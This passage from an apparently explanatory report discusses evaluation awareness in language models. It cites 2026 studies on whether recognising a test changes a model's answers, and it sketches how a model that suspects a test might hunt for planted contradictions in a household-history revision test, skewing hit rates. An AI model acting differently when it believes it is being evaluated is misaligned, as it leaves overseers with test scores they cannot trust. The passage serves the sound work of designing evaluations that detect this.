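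It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect differed in size and direction between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little or not at all. Still, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator took the problem seriously enough to decline to issue an alignment assessment.

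In a test of revision, a model that suspects it is being tested may search the history for a planted contradiction, which it wouldn't do for a real household. If it then flags more of everything, false alarms on the controls will rise. But if it only becomes more careful, the controls will look normal and the hit rate will be higher than it would be with a real household. The tester can ask the model in a separate conversation whether the boiler transcripts look like a test, and report the answer with the scores.
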